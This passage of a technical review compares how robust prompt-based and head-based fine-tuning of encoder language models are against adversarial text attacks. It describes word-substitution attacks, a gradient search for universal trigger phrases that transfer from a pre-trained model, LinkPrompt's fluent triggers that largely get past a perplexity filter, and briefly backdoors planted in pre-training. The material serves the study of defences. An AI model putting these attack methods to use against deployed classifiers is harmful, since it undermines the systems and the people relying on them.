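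The developer first writes several templates. For BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, "Answer to the question is ___" and "I think ___" go before the input, while "The answer is ___" and a bare blank go after it. The answer words are "true" and "false". For each template, the model gives every word in its vocabulary a logit, the raw score that it would normally convert into a probability. Let z_t(a) be the logit of answer word a in template t, A_y the answer words for label y, and T the number of templates. The score of label y is

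s(y) = (1/T) Σ_t max z_t(a), where the maximum runs over the words a in A_y,

and MVP predicts the label with the highest score.

Take a film review, two templates and two answer words per label, with invented logits:

| Template | great | good | terrible | bad | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This movie is ___" | 4.1 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| "A ___ film" | 2.2 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
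| Mean | | | | | 3.55 | 3.10 |

The prediction is positive, although the second template alone would give negative. In the main experiments, each label's only answer word is its own name, so taking the maximum over answer words has no effect and only the averaging over four templates matters.

A second version of MVP adds implicit adversarial training with a single gradient step. If g is the gradient of the error with respect to the embeddings of the input, the training program shifts them by

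δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂, with ε at most 1,

and leaves the embeddings of the template, which an attacker can't alter, where they are.

### Accuracy under attack

Raman and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base three times in each setting, with different random seeds, and attacked every model on the same 1,000 test items. They used TextFooler, BERT-Attack, adversarial misspellings and the synonym part of TextBugger. The attacks could change at most 30% of the words in AG News, a dataset of news stories in four topics, and at most 10% in the other datasets. The 10% limit partly explains why the head-tuned model keeps 40.2% accuracy on the short film reviews of SST-2, whereas the original TextFooler changed about one word in six on similar reviews and left BERT with 11.5%.

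The table gives robust accuracy under TextFooler, with clean accuracy in brackets. All figures are percentages.

| Training | SST-2 | AG News | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head fine-tuning | 40.2 (93.6) | 42.9 (94.5) | 28.2 (80.6) |
| Head fine-tuning, single-step adversarial | 44.0 (93.6) | 47.7 (94.4) | 39.0 (78.9) |
| AMDA | 41.8 (93.8) | 44.3 (94.1) | 32.0 (79.2) |
| FreeLB++ | 43.4 (94.0) | 46.9 (94.4) | 37.2 (80.6) |
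| InfoBERT | 43.6 (94.0) | 48.0 (94.5) | 38.0 (81.5) |
| MVP | 46.9 (93.9) | 51.5 (94.3) | 42.9 (82.0) |
| MVP, single-step adversarial | 53.8 (93.8) | 62.7 (94.4) | 52.2 (81.1) |

AMDA adds adversarial examples and mixtures of existing examples to the training data. FreeLB++ takes ten gradient steps where the single-step method takes one. InfoBERT adds a penalty meant to suppress noisy information inside the model. All of them, like MVP, leave clean accuracy almost unchanged. On BoolQ the figures imply that TextFooler succeeds on 65% of the items that the head-tuned model gets right, 48% with MVP and 36% with MVP plus adversarial training. (Some of those successes are not clean wins for the attacker, because people labelled only 74% of such examples correctly, against 85% of unaltered ones.)

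Across the three datasets and four attacks, MVP beats head fine-tuning by about 8 points on average. Raman and colleagues report a 3.5-point lead over adversarial training. That matches MVP's average lead over InfoBERT, but its average lead over the best competing method in each test is 2.7 points, and its lead on misspelled film reviews is 0.1. With 1,000 test items, a robust accuracy near 43% has a margin of error of about three points, and repeating the training with new seeds doesn't reduce this because the test items stay the same. The lead over head fine-tuning is far too large to be due to chance. Several of the individual leads over adversarial training could be, though MVP comes out ahead in all twelve tests.

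Adversarial training also helps MVP more than it helps a model with a classifier on top. Single-step adversarial training adds 6.4 points on average to MVP and 4.9 to the classifier model. MVP with adversarial training beats the best competing method by about nine points.

BERT-base gives the same ranking, with somewhat smaller leads. The gain varies by task on two further datasets. On DBPedia, which has fourteen labels, robust accuracy under TextFooler rises from 43.8% to 57.2% with MVP and to 82.7% with adversarial training added. On MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases, it rises only from 41.5% to 44.8% with MVP and to 46.6% with adversarial training added.

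GPT-2 is an exception to the claim that MVP outperforms adversarial training. On AG News, MVP raises its robust accuracy from 27.6% to 31.4%, but single-step adversarial training with an ordinary classifier reaches 39.6%. On BoolQ, MVP raises robust accuracy from 20.2% to 28.7%, but it also raises clean accuracy from 61.0% to 72.5%. Much of the robustness gain on BoolQ occurs because the head-tuned GPT-2 never learned the task well.

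Raman and colleagues used batches of 8 for MVP and 32 for head fine-tuning, at the same learning rate, so MVP models received four times as many weight updates per pass through the data. There is no particular reason to think this made MVP more robust, but the paper doesn't rule it out.

### Training data and cost

MVP needs fewer labelled examples than head fine-tuning. On AG News, a model trained with MVP on 5% of the data, about 6,000 stories, is roughly as robust as a head-tuned model trained on all of it. With 60 stories, a head-tuned model barely learns the task, but a model trained with MVP does well. On BoolQ, a head-tuned model trained on 200 examples is no better than guessing.

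This complicates the comparison, since a model that has learned the task better will usually get more altered inputs right too. Raman and colleagues therefore trained both kinds of model on varying amounts of data and compared those with equal clean accuracy. MVP was still more robust. The result doesn't show what happens when training data are scarce and clean accuracies differ, and Nookala and colleagues report less favourable results for few-shot prompting.

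Raman and colleagues estimate that MVP takes twice the computation of standard training, much less than they estimate for earlier adversarial methods. Prediction is also slower with MVP. Classifying 2,000 long film reviews took 23.3 seconds with a classification head, 24.5 seconds with one template and 35.7 seconds with four.

### Does a random classifier damage the model?

Raman and colleagues offer three explanations for the gain and test each by changing parts of the method. The first is that the new classifier starts from random values, so training it may disturb the useful features that the model learned in pre-training. In RoBERTa, the classifier consists of a dense layer of 768 × 768 weights, about 590,000 in all, and an output layer with 768 weights per label.

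The idea comes from work on images. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only a new output layer. Across ten datasets, fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on images like those in training (85% vs. 83%) but less accurate on other kinds of images (59% vs. 66%).

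They analysed a simple model, f(x) = vᵀBx, where B turns the input into features and v is the head. Suppose, for example, that the correct output is x₁ + x₂ and pre-training has already produced this sum as a feature, so the head only has to multiply it by 1. All the training inputs have x₂ = 0. If the randomly initialised head starts at 0.5, every prediction is half of what it should be. Fine-tuning in very small steps then raises the head and the feature's weight on x₁ together until their product is 1, at about 0.83 and 1.20. The weight on x₂ stays at 1, because no training input involves x₂. The model now fits the training data perfectly, but for an input with x₁ = 0 it predicts 0.83x₂, whereas the pre-trained feature with a head of 1 would have given the correct answer, x₂.

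The remedy is to fit the head first and then fine-tune the whole model. In the example, linear probing would move the head from 0.5 to 1, leaving no error for fine-tuning to correct. On the ten image datasets, this two-step method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1 point on familiar images and 10 points on unfamiliar ones. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) analyses the method in language models.

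Kumar and colleagues did not study attacks, but an attack may fill a text with words that are rare in the training data, which would push the text in directions where fine-tuning has left the features and the output layer mismatched. To test this, Raman and colleagues built four classifiers that need no template, two of which start with an output layer fitted by linear probing. The table gives robust accuracy under TextFooler.

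| Model | Randomly initialised part | BoolQ | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head fine-tuning | Dense layer and output layer | 28.2% | 42.9% |
| Output layer only | Output layer | 37.4% | 46.7% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | None | 37.5% | 46.5% |
| The same with a dense layer | Dense layer | 33.9% | 44.2% |
| Answer-word scores, no template | None | 36.5% | 47.2% |
| MVP with one template | None | 35.9% | 48.6% |

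The model in the fifth row scores the answer words at the position where head fine-tuning attaches its classifier. It uses the pre-trained output layer, but no blank or template.

Deleting the dense layer raises robust accuracy on BoolQ by 9.2 points. This is the paper's most useful result for anyone who wants to keep an ordinary classifier, because the change takes no extra work and makes the model smaller. Fitting the output layer in advance adds almost nothing, so starting it from random values does little harm, at least with so few labels.

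The explanation fits the model with linear probing and a dense layer less well. Raman and colleagues write that this model is over 10% more robust than head fine-tuning, but their table shows a gain of 5.7 points on BoolQ and 1.4 on AG News. If random weights were the whole problem, it should do about as badly as head fine-tuning. The random dense layer apparently sits between the pre-trained model and the fitted output layer, so at the start of training it scrambles the features the output layer was fitted to. Perhaps the fitted layer still helps because its weights start at a sensible size, but the paper doesn't test this.

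If distorted features are part of the problem, MVP should also cope better with unfamiliar data that nobody has tampered with. Raman and colleagues trained models on 1,000 reviews from each of five sentiment datasets and tested them on all five. When a model faces reviews from the four datasets it was not trained on, average accuracy is 89.2% for MVP, 87.4% for linear probing followed by fine-tuning, and 86.7% for head fine-tuning. (The paper's own averages include tests on the training dataset, which makes the differences slightly smaller.)

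Something similar happens in newer models that generate text. *CLSGen* (2026) tracks the text such a model generates while it is trained to classify through a separate head. Agreement between the generated answers and the head's predictions falls from the start of training. This supports the idea that training only for classification damages what the model had already learned about language, but the experiment includes no attacks, so it doesn't show whether the damage makes the model less robust.

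### Does it help to keep the task from pre-training?

RoBERTa was pre-trained to fill in missing words, and MVP fine-tunes it to do the same task. The second explanation is that keeping the task the same preserves robustness. Raman and colleagues tested this by training a RoBERTa that started from random weights instead of pre-trained ones.

| Model without pre-training | BoolQ, clean | BoolQ, TextFooler | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler |
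|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head fine-tuning | 67.0% | 14.8% | 89.5% | 13.4% |
| MVP with one template | 67.5% | 11.7% | 90.1% | 12.2% |

MVP loses its advantage. Head fine-tuning looks slightly better, although results vary by up to four points between seeds and MVP does better under the TextBugger attack on AG News.

Raman and colleagues conclude that alignment with pre-training is crucial. Their experiment shows only that MVP's advantage depends on pre-training, which both explanations predict, so it can't distinguish between them. Under the first explanation, a model with random weights has no good features for a random classifier to distort, so removing the classifier should make no difference.

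The earlier ablations are a somewhat better test of whether filling in a blank improves robustness. One classifier uses MVP's output layer and answer words but no template, so it never fills in a blank. If filling in blanks mattered a great deal, MVP should clearly beat it. On BoolQ the classifier reaches 36.5%, within the range of 35.9% to 38.5% that MVP reaches with each of its four templates alone. On AG News, MVP with one template leads by 1.4 points, which is less than the variation between seeds. Results under TextBugger are similar, at 46.0% against 44.6% on BoolQ and 66.7% against 67.3% on AG News. So filling in a blank seems to add a point or two at most. Reusing the pre-trained output layer might still help, but an ordinary output layer does just as well on BoolQ once the dense layer is removed.

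In an appendix, Raman and colleagues defend the alignment explanation with another comparison. They gave MVP answer words from unused slots in RoBERTa's vocabulary, so the embeddings had to be learned from scratch. This adds about as many new weights as a plain output layer, yet MVP reached 41.2% on BoolQ and the plain output layer reached 37.4%. But MVP appears to have used four templates here, while a plain output layer has none to average over, and averaging alone could produce the 3.8-point difference.

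### Do the answer words matter?

The third explanation, that words such as "sports" or "true" stabilise the prediction through their meaning, seems to account for little of the robustness. Raman and colleagues replaced these words with names, so that a model for AG News had to predict "jack" for one topic, "john" for another, and "ann" and "ruby" for the remaining two. Robust accuracy under TextFooler fell only from 51.5% to 50.3% on AG News and from 42.9% to 42.1% on BoolQ, and clean accuracy dropped by about a point on both. With a full training set, the model can evidently learn to attach any label to any word.

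Using more answer words per label helps a little. With four templates, going from one word per label to four (such as "true", "correct", "valid" and "accurate") raised robust accuracy from 42.9% to 46.1% on BoolQ and from 51.4% to 54.0% on AG News. With one template, the gain on BoolQ was only 1.5 points. Nobody tried four unrelated names per label, so it is unclear whether the synonyms help because of their meaning or their number.

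The finding about names shouldn't be generalized to every model that answers in words. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) varies the format in which Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, must write its labels after fine-tuning. On one dataset, its F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, was 0.753 with short codes and 0.850 with a list in the JSON data format. On another, where a text can have several labels, the scores were 0.262 and 0.838. Each score comes from a single training run and was measured on unaltered text. MVP is probably much less sensitive to how labels are written, because it only compares the scores of a few fixed words, while Mistral has to generate the whole label correctly.

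### How much comes from averaging over templates?

As Raman and colleagues add templates, robust accuracy under TextFooler on BoolQ rises from 35.9% to 37.4%, 40.8% and then 42.9%. The pattern on AG News is less regular (48.6%, 50.8%, 48.4% and 51.4%), and the result for three templates varies by 3.4 points between seeds.

Averaging makes the attacker's search harder. In the example with the film review, the first template favours positive by 1.2 and the second favours negative by 0.3, so the combined margin is +0.45. Suppose a synonym lowers the first margin to 1.0 and the second to −0.8. The combined margin is still +0.1, so the prediction stays positive. TextFooler has access only to the combined scores, so it has to find replacements that make the combined margin negative. A synonym that lowered the second margin to −2.5 would flip the combined prediction even if the first template still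 gave the right answer. Averaging therefore helps when the templates fail on different words.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) supports averaging with a more general argument. Let p_t be the label probabilities under template t for the original text and q_t those for the altered one. For any distance D that is jointly convex, such as total variation,

D(mean of p_t, mean of q_t) ≤ mean of D(p_t, q_t).

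An alteration thus never changes the averaged prediction more than it changes the individual predictions on average. MVP averages logits rather than probabilities, but the same holds for the margin between two labels, because the change in an average can't exceed the average size of the changes. The average won't necessarily beat the best single template, but on BoolQ it does, by 42.9% to 38.5%.

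Other researchers use the same idea without fine-tuning the model. *Mind Your Format* (2024) averages label probabilities over several templates so that in-context learning depends less on the choice of template, which requires one run of the model per template. *CR-UTP* (2024) combines several prompts in one model because training several models would take too much computation. Both use prompts to get an ensemble without training several models, and MVP with four templates can be understood the same way.

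It is now possible to divide up the gain of 14.7 points on BoolQ. The single-template result of 35.9% comes from "I think ___", which happens to be the weakest of the four:

| Template | Robust accuracy on BoolQ |
|---|---|
| "Answer to the question is ___" | 38.5% |
| "The answer is ___" | 38.1% |
| "Ruby emerald ___" | 36.8% |
| A bare blank | 36.1% |
| "I think ___" | 35.9% |
| None (head fine-tuning) | 28.2% |

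The four real templates average 37.2%, 9.0 points above head fine-tuning. The best classifier without a template gains 9.3 points. So roughly the first nine points come from dropping the random dense layer, which a developer can do without writing a prompt. The other five or six come from combining four templates. The wording contributes very little, since the meaningless template "Ruby emerald" does better than two of the real ones.

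MVP gains 8.6 points on AG News. Classifiers without a template account for about four of these, one template adds perhaps one or two more, and averaging adds the remaining three. The prompt might contribute slightly more here, but the differences are about as large as the variation between seeds.

For TextBugger on BoolQ, the paper gives two figures for what appears to be the same MVP model, 46.8% in the main results and 49.8% in the ablations. Linear probing followed by fine-tuning reaches 46.4%. If the lower MVP figure is right, four templates are barely better than a well-initialised classifier in this test.

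Two comparisons are missing. Raman and colleagues changed the number of templates in training and in prediction together, so the gain from four templates could partly come from training on each text in four versions. Training with four templates and predicting with one would show how much. They also never averaged over several versions of the input with an ordinary classifier. If that worked equally well, MVP's robustness would not depend on filling in blanks. The evidence so far suggests that fine-tuning through prompts is a convenient way to avoid a badly initialised classifier and to get an ensemble with little extra compute, and that most of its advantage comes from those two things.

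### Larger and newer models

All the models in these experiments have fewer than one billion parameters. Raman and colleagues explain that the attacks were too slow for anything larger, since each took about a day on one graphics processor. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of MVP on a larger model.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned two versions of OPT, a family of models that continue a text, on long film reviews. One version had a classification head, while the other received a prompt and had to produce the word "positive" or "negative". They attacked both with a white-box method that uses gradients to choose synonyms.

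| Parameters | Clean accuracy, prompt / head | Robust accuracy, prompt / head | Difference in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 86.2% / 90.7% | 66.4% / 62.2% | +4.2 |
| 350 million | 85.6% / 91.5% | 69.2% / 66.4% | +2.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 92.3% / 93.2% | 75.2% / 76.2% | −1.1 |
| 2.7 billion | 92.0% / 93.7% | 76.5% / 77.0% | −0.5 |
| 6.7 billion | 94.1% / 94.2% | 78.6% / 77.7% | +1.0 |
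| 13 billion | 94.3% / 94.3% | 80.2% / 78.8% | +1.4 |

The prompted version is clearly more robust in the two smallest models, despite its lower clean accuracy. In models with 1.3 billion parameters or more, the difference is about a point in either direction. The experiment used one dataset and no repeated runs, so differences that small are weak evidence for either method.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues suggest that adding a classifier makes their attack easier because the attack can calculate the most damaging direction more precisely from the final layer. If so, part of the difference in robustness is specific to this attack. TextFooler uses no gradients, so this can't explain the results of Raman and colleagues.

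This is also not quite a test of MVP, because it leaves out averaging over templates, which accounted for more than a third of the gain on BoolQ. The results without a head at 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters are identical to those Yang, Zheng and colleagues list for LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. Freezing the weights leaves less scope for distorting the model's features, so a random head should do less harm. The small differences in the larger models are therefore compatible with the first explanation, but they give developers who already use LoRA little reason to expect much from a single prompt.

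Researchers still compare the two ways of reading out a label, mostly on unaltered data. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) compares the accuracy of classification heads and generated labels on such data, using Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025) includes a classifier based on masked-word prediction, which was the most accurate method on unaltered data when the models were large and training data was plentiful. The paper also tests robustness, but it deletes or replaces words at random, which is a much milder test than searching for the replacements that reduce accuracy most.

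## When does prompt-based fine-tuning make a model easier to fool?

Two sets of experiments seem to contradict the favourable results for MVP. Nookala and colleagues fine-tuned models on a few dozen examples per label and found that a popular prompting method lost a larger share of its accuracy on AdvGLUE than head fine-tuning did. In *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) found short phrases that cause errors in a pre-trained model and still cause errors in the classifiers developers build from it with prompts. The phrases they found for head-tuned classifiers had little effect.

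### Three ways to learn from a few examples

*Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (Gao, Fisch and Chen, 2020) introduces LM-BFF. A new two-label classifier on top of RoBERTa-large has 2,048 random weights, which is a lot to learn from 32 examples. LM-BFF avoids adding these weights by using a template and answer words, as MVP does. It also adds demonstrations after the review and "It was ___", such as a positive review followed by "It was great" and a negative one followed by "It was terrible". It picks demonstrations that resemble the review and, at test time, combines predictions over several sets of them. Unlike in-context learning, LM-BFF trains the model's weights.

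With so little data, the meaning of the answer words matters much more than it did for MVP, which worked almost as well with people's names. The few-shot model evidently still depends on what its answer words meant in pre-training. When Gao and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on 16 film reviews per label, clean accuracy was 92.7% with "great" and "terrible", 91.5% with "cat" and "dog", and 83.2% with "great" and "terrible" swapped. Head fine-tuning reached 81.4%.

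Pattern-exploiting training (PET) uses several templates. In the original method, described in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (Schick and Schütze, 2020), the developer fine-tunes a separate model for each template, uses these models to label a large pool of unlabelled texts, and then trains an ordinary classifier with a head on the labelled texts. Nookala and colleagues stop after the first step and average the predictions of four models, so their PET results don't measure the robustness of the final head-tuned classifier.

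iPET repeats the labelling in rounds, so that models learn from each other's labels. Nookala and colleagues used two sets of 64 examples per label, up to 500 unlabelled texts and three rounds. The model trained on one set labelled new texts for the model trained on the other. iPET thus had twice as many labelled examples as the other few-shot methods, as well as the unlabelled ones.

### The ranking depends on the measure

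Nookala and colleagues tested all these methods with ALBERT-xxlarge, a 235-million-parameter model, on six GLUE tests and their AdvGLUE counterparts. The few-shot methods used 64 examples per label. Full fine-tuning used a classification head and the complete training sets, which range from 2,490 to 392,702 examples.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
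| Full fine-tuning | 91.7% | 59.3% | 35.3% |
| Few-shot head fine-tuning | 66.2% | 50.9% | 23.1% |
| LM-BFF | 81.4% | 51.3% | 36.9% |
| PET | 78.6% | 57.2% | 27.2% |
| iPET | 80.8% | 58.1% | 28.1% |

LM-BFF has the largest relative drop in accuracy, and few-shot head fine-tuning has the smallest. But head fine-tuning's drop is small largely because its accuracy is low to begin with. On RTE, a two-label entailment task, it gets 56.9% of clean inputs right, when guessing would get 50%. Its accuracy on the adversarial versions is 53.3%, a relative drop of 6.3%.

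In adversarial accuracy, however, LM-BFF and few-shot head fine-tuning are almost level, and each is ahead on three of the six tests. LM-BFF adds 15 points of clean accuracy and almost no adversarial accuracy. This is disappointing, but it hardly supports the paper's claim that LM-BFF performs worse than head fine-tuning with the same number of examples.

Neither method performs well in absolute terms. Four of the tests have two labels and the other two have three, so random guessing would average 44.4%. LM-BFF beats that by only seven points.

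On average, PET and iPET have a smaller relative drop than full fine-tuning, but their adversarial accuracy is one or two points lower. The whole deficit comes from RTE, where full fine-tuning scores 73.0%, iPET 58.1% and PET 54.0%. PET has higher adversarial accuracy than full fine-tuning on four of the other five tests, and iPET on three. That is impressive for methods that learn from so few labelled examples, though some leads are under a point and results on several tests vary by five points or more between runs.

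AdvGLUE probably favours the few-shot methods in this comparison, because Wang and colleagues selected its word-level examples to fool conventionally trained models. A fully fine-tuned ALBERT is trained on the same data as those models and has a similar classifier, so it is likely to make similar mistakes. A model that learned the task in another way may avoid some of those mistakes without being more robust to a new attack. The good results of PET and iPET are therefore a little less impressive, and LM-BFF's poor result is more worrying.

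It is also unclear why PET does so much better than LM-BFF. Nookala and colleagues credit PET's several templates, which fits MVP's benefit from averaging. But their PET also leaves out the demonstrations, uses some different answer words and trains each model for 250 steps instead of 1,000. LM-BFF already averages over sets of demonstrations, so the difference isn't simply that PET combines several predictions. The paper doesn't report scores for the four PET models on their own or for LM-BFF without demonstrations, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

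### More examples, larger models and other encoders

Nookala and colleagues also varied the number of training examples for LM-BFF on film reviews and MNLI, a three-label entailment task. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, adversarial accuracy and, in brackets, the relative drop calculated from them.

| Examples per label | Film reviews | Entailment |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 92.6% / 56.5% (39.0%) | 69.1% / 49.1% (28.9%) |
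| 32 | 93.2% / 55.3% (40.7%) | 75.2% / 49.9% (33.6%) |
| 64 | 94.0% / 54.1% (42.4%) | 76.7% / 47.1% (38.6%) |
| 128 | 94.2% / 58.8% (37.6%) | 80.8% / 51.7% (36.0%) |
| 256 | 94.7% / 63.1% (33.4%) | 83.2% / 53.6% (35.6%) |

As examples are added, the relative drop shrinks slightly on film reviews but grows from 28.9% to 35.6% on entailment, although the paper says it shrinks on both tasks. The main comparison used 64 examples per label, which is LM-BFF's worst setting on both tasks by both measures of robustness. Some of these differences may be chance, since adversarial accuracy with 16 examples varies by about five points between runs. The finding that LM-BFF is less robust than full fine-tuning doesn't hold at every training size. With 256 examples per label, LM-BFF reaches 53.6% on adversarial entailment pairs, slightly above the 51.8% of full fine-tuning on 392,702 pairs.

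Larger models get more adversarial examples right. Adversarial accuracy on film reviews rises from 34.2% for the smallest ALBERT (12 million parameters) to 54.1% for the largest, and on entailment it rises from 32.9% to 47.1%. The relative drop from clean to adversarial accuracy shrinks from 60.0% to 42.4% on film reviews. It hardly changes on entailment (37.3% and 38.6%), because the smallest model is no better than guessing on adversarial pairs and not very good on clean ones.

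The choice of pre-trained model can matter more than the choice of prompting method. With 64 examples per label, LM-BFF's adversarial accuracy on film reviews is 58.8% with RoBERTa-large, 54.1% with ALBERT-xxlarge and 29.9% with BERT-large. BERT has learned the task, since its accuracy on unaltered reviews is only four or five points below that of the other two, but it still fails on most of the altered ones. RoBERTa's lead over ALBERT is less certain, because the paper gives ALBERT's adversarial accuracy on entailment as 47.1% in one table and 51.6% in another, apparently for the same set-up.

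### Finding phrases that a classifier inherits

Xu and colleagues consider an attacker who can download the pre-trained model but has never seen the classifier, its training data or its task. The attacker looks for a universal trigger, a short phrase that causes errors in many texts. The attacker only has to search for this phrase once, in advance, whereas TextFooler has to run a new search for every review.

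The search uses ordinary text from Wikipedia. The attacker blanks out a word in each passage, inserts a candidate phrase nearby and measures how well the model still predicts the missing word. If x is a passage with a blank, y the missing word and t the phrase, the search tries to minimise

L(t) = (1/|D|) Σ log p(y | x, t),

where the sum runs over all passages in the collection D. Gradients suggest which word to swap into the phrase next, and the search keeps the five best candidates at each step. Each phrase takes 512 passages to find. To imitate a prompt, the attacker puts the blank near the beginning or end of the passage, with the phrase at most a few words away.

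Many of the phrases look like fragments of web pages, such as button labels and bits of code. Xu and colleagues suspect that poorly cleaned training data taught the model false associations with them. Putting such a fragment in front of a film review would not change how a reader labels the review, so the result is an adversarial example, although not a subtle one. Xu and colleagues also planted backdoors during pre-training, which is a different threat because the attacker must control the model before its release.

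Prompt-based fine-tuning seems to leave the model's reaction to these phrases mostly intact. Suppose the classifier compares "good" and "bad" at the blank, where the model's internal vector is h. It answers "positive" if

m = (w_good − w_bad) · h > 0,

where w_good and w_bad are the output weights of the two words. A trigger shifts h by some amount Δ, and a positive prediction flips if (w_good − w_bad) · Δ is less than −m. If fine-tuning on 16 examples per label changes the model only slightly, Δ will be about as large as it was before. The attacker can't aim the shift at a particular label without knowing the task. A phrase that pushes every review towards "bad" flips the positive ones but makes the negative ones safer, so one phrase may work on only half of a balanced test set. It therefore helps the attacker to have several.

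### How well the phrases work

Xu and colleagues attacked RoBERTa-large classifiers for six tasks: fake reviews, fake news, hate speech, two sets of film reviews and news topics. The prompt-based classifiers had 16 training examples per label, or 64 for fake reviews and fake news. An attack succeeded if any of three phrases changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the six tasks, calculated from the paper's results. Phrase length is in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

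| Inserted phrase | Prompt-based fine-tuning | Head fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 3 tokens | 12.4% | 4.8% |
| From the search, 3 tokens | 36.0% | 4.0% |
| Random, 5 tokens | 17.7% | 7.0% |
| From the search, 5 tokens | 49.9% | 9.3% |

The 49.9% refers to phrases for which the attacker knows whether the blank comes before or after the text. All-purpose phrases do almost as well, at 48.4%, so keeping the position secret would hardly help. The success rate depends heavily on the template. On news topics, it averages 43.9% over four templates, with a standard deviation of 38.3 points, so the same phrases must be nearly harmless with some templates and very effective with others. Written templates resist the attack better than a bare blank does, and the attack weakens as the number of training examples increases.

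Random phrases flip 17.7% of the predictions of prompt-based classifiers but only 7.0% of those of head-tuned ones. These phrases weren't chosen to fool a model, so inherited triggers can't be the whole explanation. Few-shot prompt-based classifiers seem to be more sensitive to any irrelevant text, perhaps because it comes between the input and the template, which puts it close to the blank the model fills in.

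The low success rates suggest that head-tuned classifiers may resist triggers inherited from the pre-trained model, but these classifiers don't resist triggers in general. An attacker who has only the pre-trained model can't search for phrases that mislead the classification head, because the head doesn't exist yet. Xu and colleagues instead looked for phrases that most changed the vector the head would later use, but fine-tuning altered that vector so much that the phrases lost their effect. A better search might find more damaging phrases, and an attacker with access to the finished classifier certainly can. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) reports that a five-token trigger cut a DistilBERT review classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%.

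Phrases found on RoBERTa-large also fool prompt-based classifiers built from BERT-large, about 41% of the time on average. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know exactly which pre-trained model the developer used. This also suggests the weakness comes partly from something the two models share, such as similar training text.

### Filtering out the phrases

As a defence, Xu and colleagues propose deleting words that don't fit. Their filter uses GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of the input with and without each word, and removes a word if the text is more predictable without it. On film reviews, this reduced the success rate of the five-token phrases from 62.6% to 14.4% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. On hate speech, the success rate fell from 51.1% to 17.9% and clean accuracy fell by 5 points.

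These results are for phrases made without the filter in mind. Xu and Wang (2024), in *LinkPrompt*, search for phrases that are both damaging and more fluent. They add a second term to the search, so that each word of the phrase is also likely to follow the ones before it:

total = L_adv + α · L_sem,

where L_adv is low when the model fails to predict the missing words, L_sem is low when the phrase is fluent, and α sets the balance. With the best α for each task, the attack succeeds on more than 70% of inputs in all six tasks and on nearly all of them in three, though picking the best setting afterwards makes the attack look somewhat stronger than it would be in practice.

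Xu and Wang then tried a similar filter, which deletes a word if its removal changes perplexity by more than a set threshold. It left their five-token phrases with an average success rate of 54.8% on film reviews and 48.3% on hate speech, and reduced clean accuracy by about 10 and 16 points. Some phrases even worked better after filtering. The older, less fluent phrases still succeeded on 41.6% of film reviews, far more than the 14.4% that Xu and colleagues report, and *LinkPrompt* doesn't explain the difference. A perplexity filter is thus a doubtful remedy even before an attacker optimises phrases directly against it. (According to human judges, the new phrases still don't look natural, so a better detector might catch them.)

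Xu and Wang also inserted their phrases into inputs for GPT-3.5-turbo, which they prompted with instructions and demonstrations but did not fine-tune. The phrases flipped between 24% and 64% of its correct answers, depending on the task. The highest rate was for fake news, where the model's clean accuracy was only 54.9%. Many of those correct answers were probably close to guesses, which any change to the input could flip, and they report no success rate for random phrases on this model.

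### Is it good to stay close to pre-training?

Raman and colleagues argue that MVP is robust because fine-tuning continues the task from pre-training. Xu and colleagues use the same similarity between fine-tuning and pre-training to explain why prompt-based classifiers inherit the pre-trained model's weaknesses. Both could be right, because a fine-tuned model can fail from a flaw it already had or from damage caused by fine-tuning. If prompt-based fine-tuning changes the model less, it should cause less new damage but also repair fewer old flaws. Whether this makes the model more or less robust would then depend on which kind of flaw the attack exploits.

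This explanation may overstate how much closeness to pre-training matters. In the experiments of Raman and colleagues, most of MVP's advantage seems to come from avoiding a random dense layer and from averaging over four templates. Nookala and colleagues describe their classification head as a single softmax layer on top of the encoder, so their baseline appears to lack the dense layer that did most to weaken head-tuned RoBERTa. LM-BFF also uses only one template, so it has neither of MVP's main advantages. Both its failure to beat head fine-tuning and the better result for PET, which uses four templates, are what we would expect from the MVP experiments. The BERT results give some further support, since Raman and colleagues also used a single-layer head there and MVP's lead was smaller than with RoBERTa.

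The studies differ in several other ways that could affect the outcome.

| Study | Training data | Attack | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raman and colleagues | Mostly full training sets | New search against each model, changing words or letters | Robust accuracy |
| Nookala and colleagues | 64 examples per label | Static test set made against other models | Relative drop |
| Xu and colleagues | 16 or 64 examples per label | Inserted phrases found on the pre-trained model | Attack success rate |

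Scarce data can't explain the whole disagreement, since MVP was also more robust than head fine-tuning when both had little training data. But it probably explains much of the success of inherited triggers, which work less well when the classifier has more training examples. None of these studies tested inherited triggers on a model trained with MVP on a full training set.

The choice of measure only partly explains why Raman and colleagues disagree with Nookala and colleagues. Judged by adversarial accuracy, LM-BFF is no longer worse than few-shot head fine-tuning, but it isn't better either, whereas MVP is clearly better than few-shot head fine-tuning.

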